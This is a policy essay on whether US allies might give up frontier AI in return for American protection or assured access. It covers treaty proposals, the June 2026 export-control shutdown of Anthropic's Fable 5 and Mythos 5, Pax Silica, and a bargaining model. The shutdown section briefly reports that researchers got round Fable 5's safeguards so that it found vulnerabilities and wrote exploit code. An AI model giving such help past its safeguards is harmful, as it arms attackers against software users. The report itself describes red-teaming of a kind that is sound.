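An ally can forgo frontier AI and still have a large AI industry. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that the best opportunity for middle powers is in AI for factories and machines, where many of them are already strong. It also says they need enough capacity and choice of supplier to depend on others without becoming subordinate to them.

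### The draft agreement led by the United States and China

The draft by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed and most demanding proposal. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) dates the draft to November 2025 and presents it as one example of what governments could sign.

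The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires permission for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so people with a few chips at home could not easily break the ban.

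The council in charge would at first have two members, the United States and China, and could amend the agreement without a vote by the other parties. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve each medium-sized training run in writing, so Japan would need China's consent to train a model on the scale of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, could not sell one to South Korea unless Washington and Beijing both agreed. The council could admit other members, and the Netherlands would have a good claim to a seat.

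A country that joined could keep running existing models, buy new chips and develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Countries that did not join would normally get no AI chips.

Scher and colleagues mention security in only one sentence when they explain why other states would join the agreement, listing it with access to AI infrastructure as a benefit that could encourage them. They don't say who would protect whom before turning to economic sanctions. They rely mainly on fear of superintelligence. MIRI's *The Coalition* compares the agreement to the wartime alliance between the Western powers and the Soviet Union, which put their quarrels aside because Nazi Germany was a worse threat. A government that sees superintelligence this way would need little in return for joining, but a vague offer of security would hardly persuade one that doesn't.

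One article could even weaken the guarantees that allies already have. It would allow other countries to sabotage or bomb a country's AI facilities, as a last resort, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. The parties agree in advance that such an attack, if necessary and proportionate, is not aggression and doesn't justify the use of force in return. If China struck a data centre in Japan on these grounds, the United States would be expected to act against the attack under the 1960 treaty, but might have to accept it under the new agreement. The council would review the strike afterwards, but its two members might well disagree.

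The draft agreement has to cover allies because a pact between only the United States and China would not be enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but let others continue, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. That country could easily be an American ally. They acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement.

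### Chips as the reward

In *Chips for Peace* (2024), O'Keefe, a former OpenAI employee, proposed that the United States and its democratic allies commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keeping dangerous systems and the chips they depend on from countries that refused to join. The name recalls Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which promised to share civilian nuclear technology.

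O'Keefe asks allies to give up only weak regulation. Rich allies would probably pay for the benefits more often than they received them, since most of the help is meant for poorer countries. That help could include subsidised access to models, computing capacity or cash. The proposal contains no defence guarantee. Alliances matter in the proposal because the United States and its partners contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain, so they can exclude others. A member that broke the rules would risk losing access to frontier hardware and software.

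In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) models the idea more explicitly on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The NPT bars its members from exporting nuclear material to countries without international safeguards. Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, members would likewise not export large quantities of the best AI chips to a country unless an international agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. The threat of losing access would work because chips go out of date within a few years, so a country can't rely on a stockpile.

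Most of the countries that would have to enforce this are American allies. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands are all essential suppliers to the chip industry, so they would help decide who gets chips while also having to qualify for them. Belfield concedes that other countries might resent a rule that only some countries are allowed to have a dangerous technology, as many did over the NPT.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also proposes that governments treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Governments would license sales, check where chips are, and have chips shut down if someone moves them without permission. But its nonproliferation strategy is aimed at terrorists and other rogue actors. Allies would have to guard chips and models but would not have to stop training, so the strategy offers them nothing in return for stopping. Its preferred outcome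 is that several responsible states, rather than just one, have powerful AI.

The strategy proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues does give allies another reason for restraint. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that threatens to give its owner lasting dominance, first by hacking and in the worst case with missiles. If they are right, an ally with a leading AI project would become a target for China or Russia and need more protection than before. But they reject a voluntary halt for everyone, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger the halt. Scher and colleagues propose to solve that problem with inspections, backed by force if necessary.

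### Joining an American project

Another proposal in Belfield's paper would come much closer to ending allies' own programmes. The United States, its allies and the leading companies would build frontier models together, as several of them developed the F-35 fighter. The computers would be in the United States. The US government would make the final decisions after consulting the others, who could withdraw if they objected strongly enough. Allies would use the finished models over the internet, or licensed companies in each country would receive copies.

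If the project went well, manufacturers would sell their newest chips to it first, and perhaps to nobody else for a time. National developers could join the project or make smaller models with older chips, so an ally would forgo an independent frontier programme without signing a ban.

Belfield suggests that allies shut out of an American project could threaten to start their own joint project, using Dutch and East Asian chip suppliers, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. But East Asian allies rely on the United States for their defence against China. Washington could threaten to stop defending them, and Belfield doubts that they could defend themselves or that Britain or France would extend nuclear protection to them. France has since given several partners a role in its deterrent, but only in Europe, so the doubt still applies to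 Japan and South Korea.

Belfield also recalls a discouraging precedent. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, the American effort that built the first atomic bomb, but had no part in its decisions. After the war the United States denied them access to the weapon, and Britain then built its own.

### Benefit-sharing and power-sharing

*Chips for Peace* and Belfield's project both promise to share something. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* lists three ways to do so, which are providing resources such as computing power and data, widening access to AI systems, and handing over part of the money from AI. Whether any of these could compensate an ally for forgoing a national programme depends on the distinction between benefit-sharing and power-sharing that michel (2024) draws in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, a post on the Effective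 Altruism Forum.

Benefit-sharing leaves the balance of power between giver and receiver roughly unchanged. Examples are cash, new medicines, or monitored access to a model at least a generation behind the best. Power-sharing changes that balance, for example by giving the receiver unmonitored use of the best models, military technology, or a real say in how the United States develops and uses AI. The two overlap, since a large enough payment also confers power if nobody can take it back.

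In michel's view, a country asked to give up something as important as its own advanced AI programme may need a share of power in return. A programme gives a country some control over its future, and money can make up for losing that control only while the payments continue. If the United States later broke the deal, it would still have the technology and the other country would have very little. The post's example is China, which has far more to fear from American dominance than Canada does, but Canada might share the concern because an American president has talked of annexing it.

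To share power over AI, the United States would have to let an ally sometimes block or change US decisions. A seat in meetings, like the one West Germany got in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, would not necessarily give an ally that power. Belfield thinks Washington is unlikely to grant such power even in a joint project, because it would not want to risk deadlock or being outvoted.

michel's post lists American protection in a war, and in extreme cases a nuclear umbrella, among the possible benefits. Of all these proposals, it most explicitly offers protection in return for giving up frontier AI. But a treaty ally already has that promise, so the United States could bargain with it only by strengthening it or threatening to withdraw it.

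A country's bargaining power also depends on when it negotiates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the United States and China could each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of controlling everything. They could agree on such a split before either had superintelligence, but afterwards the winner would have no reason to share. A smaller ally has less bargaining power because it has little chance of winning, and so gives up little by leaving the race. The Netherlands can instead bargain with its chipmaking machines and South Korea with its memory chips, but only while the United States still needs them.

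### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

Forgoing nuclear weapons cost countries relatively little, because the weapons earn no income. West Germany and Japan became rich without them. A frontier model, however, is a product that companies sell and other industries use. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, published in Oxford in November 2025, argues that countries without one face a choice between "dependency and weakness". They can adopt American or Chinese systems, which the suppliers can exploit, or limit their use of those systems, in which case their economies and armed forces may fall behind.

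Civilian and military uses are also harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. Most nuclear power stations use uranium enriched to about 5 per cent, while weapons usually need about 90 per cent, and inspectors can measure the difference. Belfield compares a joint AI project to a central enrichment plant that sends safe fuel to power stations, with monitors to stop licensed users from copying the model or retraining it for dangerous purposes. The comparison is less convincing for the models themselves, because a model that can find security flaws in a hospital's software can find them for an attacker too. O'Keefe likewise warns that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium.

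AI changes much faster than nuclear weapons technology. A bomb designed in the 1970s would still destroy a city, so a country that gave up its programme then could return to much the same task twenty years later. An AI laboratory that closed for five years would reopen with obsolete chips and no recent experience. Better algorithms would make it cheaper to reproduce the models it had been working on when it closed, but those would be far behind the frontier by then. Forgoing frontier AI for a few years could therefore be harder to undo than pausing a nuclear programme for as long.

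Verification is in some respects easier for AI than for nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could find data centres with the power of about 10,000 H100s, and that those ten times larger are hard to hide. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. The supply chain is also narrow. Belfield notes that items controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an export-control body, each have 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

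But finding a data centre doesn't reveal whether its chips are training a new model or running an old one. To tell the difference, inspectors would need regular access, cameras or records from the chips. Research is even harder to monitor, because a better algorithm may exist only in a few people's heads.

The biggest difference for an ally may be how easily a supplier can take the technology back. The United States can, within hours, cut off access to a model that runs on American computers, but it can't recall a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, once an ally has a copy. O'Keefe warns that a country must not be able to leave the agreement and keep the chips and models it received, but an ally that had closed its own programme would want to be able to keep them if Washington changed its mind.

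### Restraint as the allies' own aim

Most of these proposals assume someone has to persuade or pay allies to hold back. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* instead assumes that middle powers want nobody, including the United States, to build superintelligence. It calls the alternative the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power sides with a superpower and hopes the superpower will still respect its sovereignty after gaining overwhelming power. An ally that trusts Washington's intentions would still have to trust it not to lose control of the AI.

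Two nuclear powers can deter each other for decades because neither can escape retaliation. But if AI takes over AI research, the leader's advantage might keep growing until nobody could deter it. Middle powers would need to act before that happened.

Under the proposal, members would join a system of limits and inspections such as the one in MIRI's draft. They would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. If a non-member pursued more dangerous research, all members would move together from export controls to sanctions and finally to economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and at least 20 per cent of the world's population, so no country would have to confront a superpower alone.

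America's treaty allies in NATO and the Pacific produce roughly a third of the world's output but have about an eighth of its people, so they would need India, or several other large countries, to reach the threshold. They would also have to threaten an embargo against the country that defends them. The United States could then press each ally separately to leave the group, just as the Pentagon sent its questionnaire to one capital at a time. Allies that still depended on American troops would find that pressure hard to resist, because they would have more to lose than allies that had stopped counting on them.

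The proposal also depends on acting early because, by its own account, even complete economic isolation may not stop a superpower once it thinks superintelligence is close.

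## Access to American AI as a second promise

An ally that gives up developing frontier AI will still want to use it, and in practice would have to get it from the United States or China. The United States would therefore need to promise assured access to its models and chips as well as protection. Anyone with an account can see every day whether an American model still works, whereas allies may never learn whether the United States would fight for them. Two of the best American models stopped working for 18 days in June 2026.

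### The shutdown of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable was open to the public and had strong safeguards against such use. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was limited to a small number of vetted organisations doing defensive work under Project Glasswing.

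A week earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that invited developers to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before release. The order ruled out mandatory licensing. Anthropic showed its model to the government in advance, and the two worked together on the risks, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

At 5.21 pm on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter placing both models under export controls. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Foreign governments lost access along with companies and individuals, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, and calls this the first use of export controls to restrict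 foreign access to frontier models. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

The letter cited national security but gave no details. A report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable's safeguards, prompted the order. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If the result is right, the order stopped a hospital in Leeds from using an American model for something it could still do with a Chinese one.

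The order made no exception for allies. It barred even the cyber defenders of America's international partners, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, yet the order put the same restrictions on British and Russian citizens.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
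|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public, worldwide | Vetted Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | Some US organisations |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Some US organisations, with talks continuing about others |

Washington restored access for Americans first. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that work with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress", according to Fortune (2026), and some US organisations regained access to Mythos. Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models, writing in a letter quoted by Cybersecurity News (2026) that a licence was "no longer required" to export them.

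By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, and computing power to test them. According to Fortune, Lutnick said the two weeks had been spent ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. When Fable came back on 1 July, the European Commission was still hoping to negotiate access to Mythos.

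### A kill switch or an improvised response?

Before June, Europeans had worried about an American "kill switch", meaning the power to turn off technology they depend on. ECFR's *Get over your X* described a scenario in which Trump gives himself that power in November 2026 and remarks that some countries might not be allies in future. After the real order, Euronews' *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026) described Europe's fears as confirmed.

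Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, thinks those fears were overblown. In Reiners's view, the order was a hasty response to an alleged security problem, and the administration used export controls because it had no other tool. If it had wanted to coerce allies, it had less self-destructive options than ordering one of the country's most profitable companies to stop serving customers.

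The events of June mostly support Reiners. Washington asked nothing of any ally, so the order was not a conditional threat. It ended once Anthropic had dealt with the reported technique, and it disrupted American users too. It also damaged the administration's own policy of getting the world to adopt American AI. Brookings said the order had "set fire" to that policy.

The use of export controls also explains why the order singled out foreigners. These controls apply to foreigners, and they treat showing a controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. A government worried about a flaw in the safeguards should otherwise care about misuse by users of any nationality. Any motive besides security may well have been domestic, since the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of its models.

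This is only partly reassuring for an ally, because a country can escape coercion by giving in, but no concession would have protected it from an order unrelated to its behaviour. The closest parallel is the Pentagon's pause in munitions for Ukraine in July 2025, which Ukraine had done nothing to cause.

The next order might also do less harm to the United States. In June, Americans lost access because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. HSF Kramer notes that the company has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on nationality. If AI companies become able to verify users' nationality, a president could cut off Germany without cutting off Americans, who would then have less reason to complain. The companies would still object, because they need foreign revenue to pay for their data centres.

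Washington could also coerce allies deliberately. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, says Washington is likely to use access as both "carrot and stick" for as long as American companies keep their lead, whoever is president. Reiners does not rule out coercion either, and writes that Washington wants allies to be loyal to American technology while reserving the right to exploit its dominance.

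### Trusted partners and unpublished rules

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while the ban was in force. The six members besides the United States are all its treaty allies. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), citing three diplomatic sources, reports that the leaders discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban.

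These partners could be countries or companies, as techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* explains. If Washington trusts France as a country, French ministries and laboratories get the models, but if it trusts only a few French companies, it decides which parts of the French economy have them, and the French government may have none.

For the first time, the heads of several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, joined G7 leaders in a working session, according to the G7 Research Group. French President Emmanuel Macron said he had forcefully urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself. He also warned that American companies could lose value if access went on and off like a light switch, according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz said the technology should be available to all countries and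 that Europe needed to catch up, The National (2026) reported.

The order's withdrawal on 30 June removed the immediate need for an exemption. NATO's leaders met in Ankara a week later and argued mainly about military spending and Iran. The EU was pursuing access separately, through a delegation in Washington that was working out the scope of a technology dialogue. According to Axios, the two sides expected the dialogue to cover frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. Reiners wrote in October that American controls on frontier models had only tightened since the G7 talks.

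Some of that tightening affected Americans too. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. It held off on a broad release until the administration gave its approval in early July. Later that month CNBC reported, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that officials had begun deciding which companies and other bodies could use new frontier models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

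In early August the administration finished a framework for reviewing such models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies can hardly treat the framework as voluntary after what happened to Anthropic. The think tank is a persistent critic of Trump, but OpenAI's delayed launch supports its argument. Conner (2026), the think tank's vice president for technology policy, wrote in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that the framework was still secret and that it was unclear whether it would prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

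Allies could not read the framework that might decide whether they get the next American model, whereas they can at least read the North Atlantic Treaty and argue about which action a member "deems necessary". The Commerce Department also kept the power to withdraw access again.

### What Pax Silica promises

Pax Silica is the closest thing allies have to a written American promise of access. It is a State Department initiative on the supply chains for AI, from minerals and chips to finished models. *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025) records seven signatories on 12 December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25, according to ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank.

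In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, signatories say only that they "will endeavor", or try, "to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. The text does not define a trusted partner or state that every signatory is one. It has no complaints procedure and no notice period before a government cuts off access. Even in the ANZUS treaty, one of the looser American defence commitments, each party declares that it would act.

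The declaration also does not ask anyone to give up frontier AI. Its signatories encourage partnerships on "frontier foundation models", among other technologies, and agree that economic security requires "reducing excessive dependencies". They probably had China in mind, but a European minister could quote the second phrase to justify a European model.

Thirty-five countries have signed a second text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. They favour light regulation, hope to expand access to computing power, and want to advance trusted AI models, both open and closed. The statement encourages building more AI but does not guarantee anyone the use of models Americans have already built.

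The EU debated for weeks whether to join Pax Silica because some feared it would limit the EU's freedom to make its own rules (Bertuzzi, 2026). According to Reiners, France objected until it received informal guarantees that the EU would not have to copy American export controls on chip technology, such as ASML's machines. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, then went to Washington to sign. He first asked for a guarantee of future access to advanced American chips and models, but did not get even an informal one.

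The European Commission announced on 25 June that it had signed the Pax Silica declaration, when European users still could not open Fable. It evidently thought membership was worth having without a guarantee of access. *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (European Commission, 2026) presents international cooperation as a contribution to Europe's own "tech sovereignty", meaning its ability to make or choose technology without depending too much on others.

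Membership has not protected signatories from new controls on chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Singapore (one of the seven founders), Thailand (a treaty ally), Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil. The department cited the risk that chips would be diverted, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States, so an American company in Singapore may avoid a licence that its local competitor needs.

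A licence requirement is less strict than a ban, and the United States has a real problem with Chinese companies using chips in other countries. BIS (2026), the part of the Commerce Department that issued the rule, says it aims to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through remote computing. Still, Singapore had signed a declaration about access less than a year before the rule.

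Political loyalty may matter too. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, has said that members must be "fundamentally aligned with the United States on broader geopolitical issues", as reported in Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China*. That resembles the Pentagon's question to NATO allies about public support for American foreign policy. But the EU joined after opposing Trump over Greenland, so Washington does not seem to apply the condition strictly. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* defends the initiative overall but reports that critics call its membership inconsistent because Canada is not a member.

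*Pax Silica*, a paper from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, distinguishes allies that help build the technology from clients that only buy it. If the US cut off access to its AI, the Netherlands could respond by withholding its chipmaking machines, but most allies have no comparable product.

### Helberg's case against building at home

On 23 June, eleven days into the ban, Helberg published *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, an essay against countries building complete AI industries of their own. It is the nearest thing to an American request that allies leave frontier AI to the United States. Helberg directs the criticism at the United Nations, where reports by the secretary-general call for every country to have an "irreducible minimum" of AI capacity. But the argument applies equally to France or Japan, and Decode39's *America’s new tech doctrine is built around trusted allies*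 interprets the broader message as one for America's allies.

Helberg compares governments to companies, which earn little by copying an existing product in a crowded market and do better by inventing something new and having the market to themselves. In Helberg's view, if forty governments each pay for a national model, they will all be reproducing last year's technology for markets too small to support it, and frontier models will have advanced before they finish. Helberg would have them buy existing technology from trusted partners and spend their money on something nobody else makes.

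The essay's main example is 5G, the current generation of mobile networks. The United States had no national champion making the core equipment, so American companies bought it from allies and focused on the cloud services and software that run over the networks.

Helberg is probably right that most national models will lose money. Some Europeans have similar doubts about copying. Meyers (2026) argues that Europe should judge itself by whether it makes technologies the rest of the world can't do without, and worry less about steering customers towards European suppliers. But a government may want its own model as insurance, which people don't usually expect to make a profit. Reiners complains that Helberg never addresses why Europeans want sovereignty, a serious omission in an essay published during the ban.

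The 5G comparison also leaves out which governments control the supply. The United States could buy network equipment from companies in Sweden, Finland or South Korea, so if one government had cut it off, it would still have had two other sources. An ally that buys frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has three suppliers but depends on one government, and the June order could have named all three companies.

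In the essay, Helberg offers advice without promising protection or access in return for restraint, or threatening anyone who ignores it. The State Department went further on a related subject that February, when it sent a cable telling American diplomats to oppose other countries' data-sovereignty measures, as Görgen recounts in *How Trump’s Data Regulation Crackdown Undermines Digital Sovereignty* (2026). However, that instruction concerned where data is stored and who controls it, not who trains models.

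The administration's export policy leaves some room for allied developers. Under the American AI Exports Program, groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data centres, models and applications, and the US government helps with financing and licences. At least 51 per cent of the hardware's value should be American, and the models should normally come from American-controlled companies. But GPPi explains that officials can make an exception for a "national champion" in its home market, so Mistral could supply the model in a package for France.

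This arrangement would suit Washington, because Mistral would survive but depend on American chips and partners. GPPi warns that the United States could also make access to restricted models conditional on buying the rest of the package. An ally would then give up other technology choices in return for access, without necessarily getting a guarantee that the access would last. The programme was still at an early stage in August 2026, with 78 applications and no published list of winners, so this remains a possibility.

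### What allies have funded and what they have announced

Allies were already paying for AI of their own before June 2026. The European Commission unveiled its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days before the order (Hullin 2026, *Building Europe's technical sovereignty*). The package therefore cannot have been a response to the shutdown, though the shutdown strengthened its supporters' case. It includes a second Chips Act to strengthen Europe's semiconductor supply. Many of its provisions for reducing dependence are due to take effect only after Trump has left office, as GMF's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* points out, so the package offers little protection against this administration.

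The larger spending programmes are older still.

| Ally | What the money is for | Planned amount | Announced or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Very large computing centres, or "gigafactories" | €20 billion, partly private | February 2025 |
| Canada | Computing power for Canadian companies and researchers | Up to C$2 billion over five years | 2024 |
| Japan | A Japanese foundation model | About ¥1 trillion over five years | December 2025 |
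| South Korea | Five teams competing to build national models | About 530 billion won | August 2025 |

These sums are small next to the cost of competing at the frontier. Japan's plan comes to a little over $1 billion a year, about a hundredth of the $125 billion a year that Leicht's proposed group of democracies would need. South Korea set its teams a target of 95 per cent of the performance of leading foreign models, which would produce a good substitute for those models but not a leading one. The European and Canadian money goes mainly on computers, and using them to train large models would be a separate decision.

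Reactions since June have mostly been statements. Merz said Europe must catch up but announced no new budget. According to Reiners, by October the EU and Canada were looking to band together to strengthen their bargaining power and explore alternatives to American AI. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to governments, told Axios that governments were deciding to work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere would profit from that decision, but Bhadelia's account fits what allies are paying for.

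A rough calculation shows why an ally might buy a weaker substitute for American frontier models but not fund a frontier programme of its own. Suppose the American models are worth 100 a year to the ally. The substitute would cost 5 a year to maintain and be worth 60 a year when the American models were unavailable. It pays for itself if the ally expects to be cut off for more than 5/60 of the time, or about 30 days a year. A frontier programme that cost 60 a year and was worth 95 a year when the American models were unavailable would pay for itself only if the ally expected to be cut off for more than 63 per cent of the time.

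The figures are invented, and they leave out export income and military uses. Still, they suggest that even a yearly repeat of the 18-day shutdown would hardly justify the cheaper substitute, especially as older American models kept working throughout. But if the ally lost access during a war or a bitter dispute with Washington, a day without the models might cost it ten times as much. Three days a year would then be enough to justify the substitute, and about 23 would justify the frontier programme.

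The cheapest substitute for American AI may be Chinese. Reiners describes open-weight models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, which anyone can download, as comparable to their American counterparts and much cheaper to run. Rohozinski notes in *Sovereignty by Download* that one version of Kimi briefly led a ranking of open-weight models in April 2026. Washington could not switch off a downloaded copy, although Beijing could stop companies from releasing newer models.

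European governments increasingly regard Chinese technology as a security risk, so they may not want it in a ministry or an army. A private company that lost access to Fable in June might worry less about that risk. It could also switch to a Chinese model within days, while building a national model takes years.

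## Does doubt about protection weaken the offer?

Allies that doubt American protection, and that saw two American AI models vanish for 18 days, seem unlikely to give up frontier AI in return for either protection or access. People usually make the argument about protection in a sentence, but it has five premises:

1. Protection can persuade an ally to give up a technology it would otherwise develop.
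2. The less an ally trusts the protection, the less it will give up in return.
3. Allies trust American protection less than they used to.
4. The United States would pay for restraint in AI with that same protection.
5. Nothing else makes up for the lost trust.

If all five are true, an offer that might have worked ten years ago would fail now.

### How well the premises hold up

The nuclear cases give only limited support to the idea that allies will accept restraint in return for protection. South Korea and West Germany both went without nuclear weapons under American protection, but Washington also threatened South Korea's supply of reactors, and West Germany signed the NPT only after a change of government. Protection probably made restraint easier to accept, but it wasn't enough by itself.

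Trust has clearly fallen in western Europe and Canada, and less clearly in Poland and South Korea. Martinez Machain (2026) wrote in April that European leaders had quietly begun considering a backup plan in case Trump took the United States out of NATO. A month later, Friedman and Graefrath (2026) complained in *Stop bargaining with Europe, start leaving* that Trump's harsh words hid how little the American military posture in Europe had changed. The Pentagon then cut its commitments to NATO's war plans in June, but allies that no longer believe the president can still see tens of thousands of American soldiers in Europe.

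The United States probably would not offer protection in return for restraint in AI. Most published proposals involve chips, access to models or a shared limit on dangerous AI, with little mention of defence. The United Arab Emirates, which has no American defence treaty, has already made such a bargain. According to Chatham House, it gave up hopes of full technological independence for privileged access to American AI, and used its money and energy resources to get good terms. A treaty ally could try the same. But if it thinks a political quarrel could lead Washington to abandon it in a war, it should also put less trust in Washington's promise of chips.

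### When an ally would accept

The link between trust and restraint is easier to examine with a simple condition. An ally does better to accept the offer if

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *V* + *B* ≥ *F*

Here *p*₁ is the ally's estimate of the chance that the United States would defend it if it gave up frontier AI, and *p*₀ is its estimate of that chance if it refused. *V* is the value of American defence to the ally, which depends on how likely an attack is and how much the ally would lose. *B* is the value of any other benefits, such as chips or access to American models, discounted for the risk that the United States withdraws them. *F* is the value of the ally's own frontier programme, minus its costs.

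The condition includes only the extra protection an ally expects from complying, because a treaty ally already has a promise of defence. If it expects the same help whether or not it complies, the promise gives it no reason to comply.

Suppose that *V* is 100, *B* is 0 and *F* is 30. All the numbers are invented.

| How the ally sees the guarantee | *p*₁ | *p*₀ | What complying adds | Does it accept? |
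|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted, whatever it does | 0.9 | 0.8 | 10 | No |
| Conditional and believed | 0.8 | 0.3 | 50 | Yes |
| Conditional but distrusted | 0.4 | 0.3 | 10 | No |

Doubt weakens the offer when it lowers *p*₁, the ally's estimate of the chance of US help if it gives up frontier AI, by more than *p*₀, its estimate if it refuses. If *p*₁ fell from 0.9 to 0.4 and *p*₀ fell from 0.8 to 0.3, the United States would lose no bargaining power over AI. It had very little to begin with, because giving up frontier AI raised the ally's chance of help by only 0.1, and that gap would stay the same. Less trust therefore does not always make an ally less willing to give up frontier AI. The ally that trusts the United States most already refuses because it expects help anyway, and the ally that distrusts the guarantee refuses because it expects little help either way.

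A greater threat makes protection more valuable by lowering *p*₀, but *p*₀ can't fall below zero, so protection can never add more than *p*₁ × *V*. With these numbers, an ally that puts *p*₁ below 0.3 would refuse the offer however serious the threat.

### Why a threat needs a believable reward

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, tested a similar idea on 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Respondents read about an imagined crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan administers. The researchers varied which country was stronger in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or had later pressed for more. People were more willing to give in when they believed both China's threat and its assurance of restraint afterwards. Greater Chinese power made the threat more believable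 but the assurance less so, while a record of keeping the earlier deal made the assurance more believable.

This experiment is only indirect evidence about allied governments, because the demand came from a rival and the respondents were ordinary citizens. But it suggests why American power doesn't easily give the US leverage over allies. A country strong enough to enforce one demand can make another, as South Korea found when it agreed to pay in return for a 15 per cent tariff and was soon threatened with a 25 per cent one.

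Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, argues that even severe threats fail when the target expects to suffer whatever it does. In the 1970s and 1980s, South Africa was under pressure over both apartheid and its nuclear programme. Its leaders concluded that yielding on the nuclear programme would not bring relief from sanctions, and they went on to build a secret nuclear arsenal. Pauly calls such demands entangled. Germany faced a milder version of this problem in 2026. It raised its defence spending, but the US still withdrew troops after a quarrel over Iran. A government considering giving up frontier AI would want to know which other disputes could still lead the US to withdraw its protection.

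Pauly's cases are South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, none of them an ally, and he distinguishes a promise to defend an ally from a promise not to punish a target. In a bargain over AI restraint, the two promises would be largely the same, because the punishment for refusing would be the loss of defence. Pauly adds that an assurance doesn't have to be perfectly believable. This is consistent with the condition, under which an ally with *p*₀ at 0.3 would accept at any *p*₁ of 0.6 or more.

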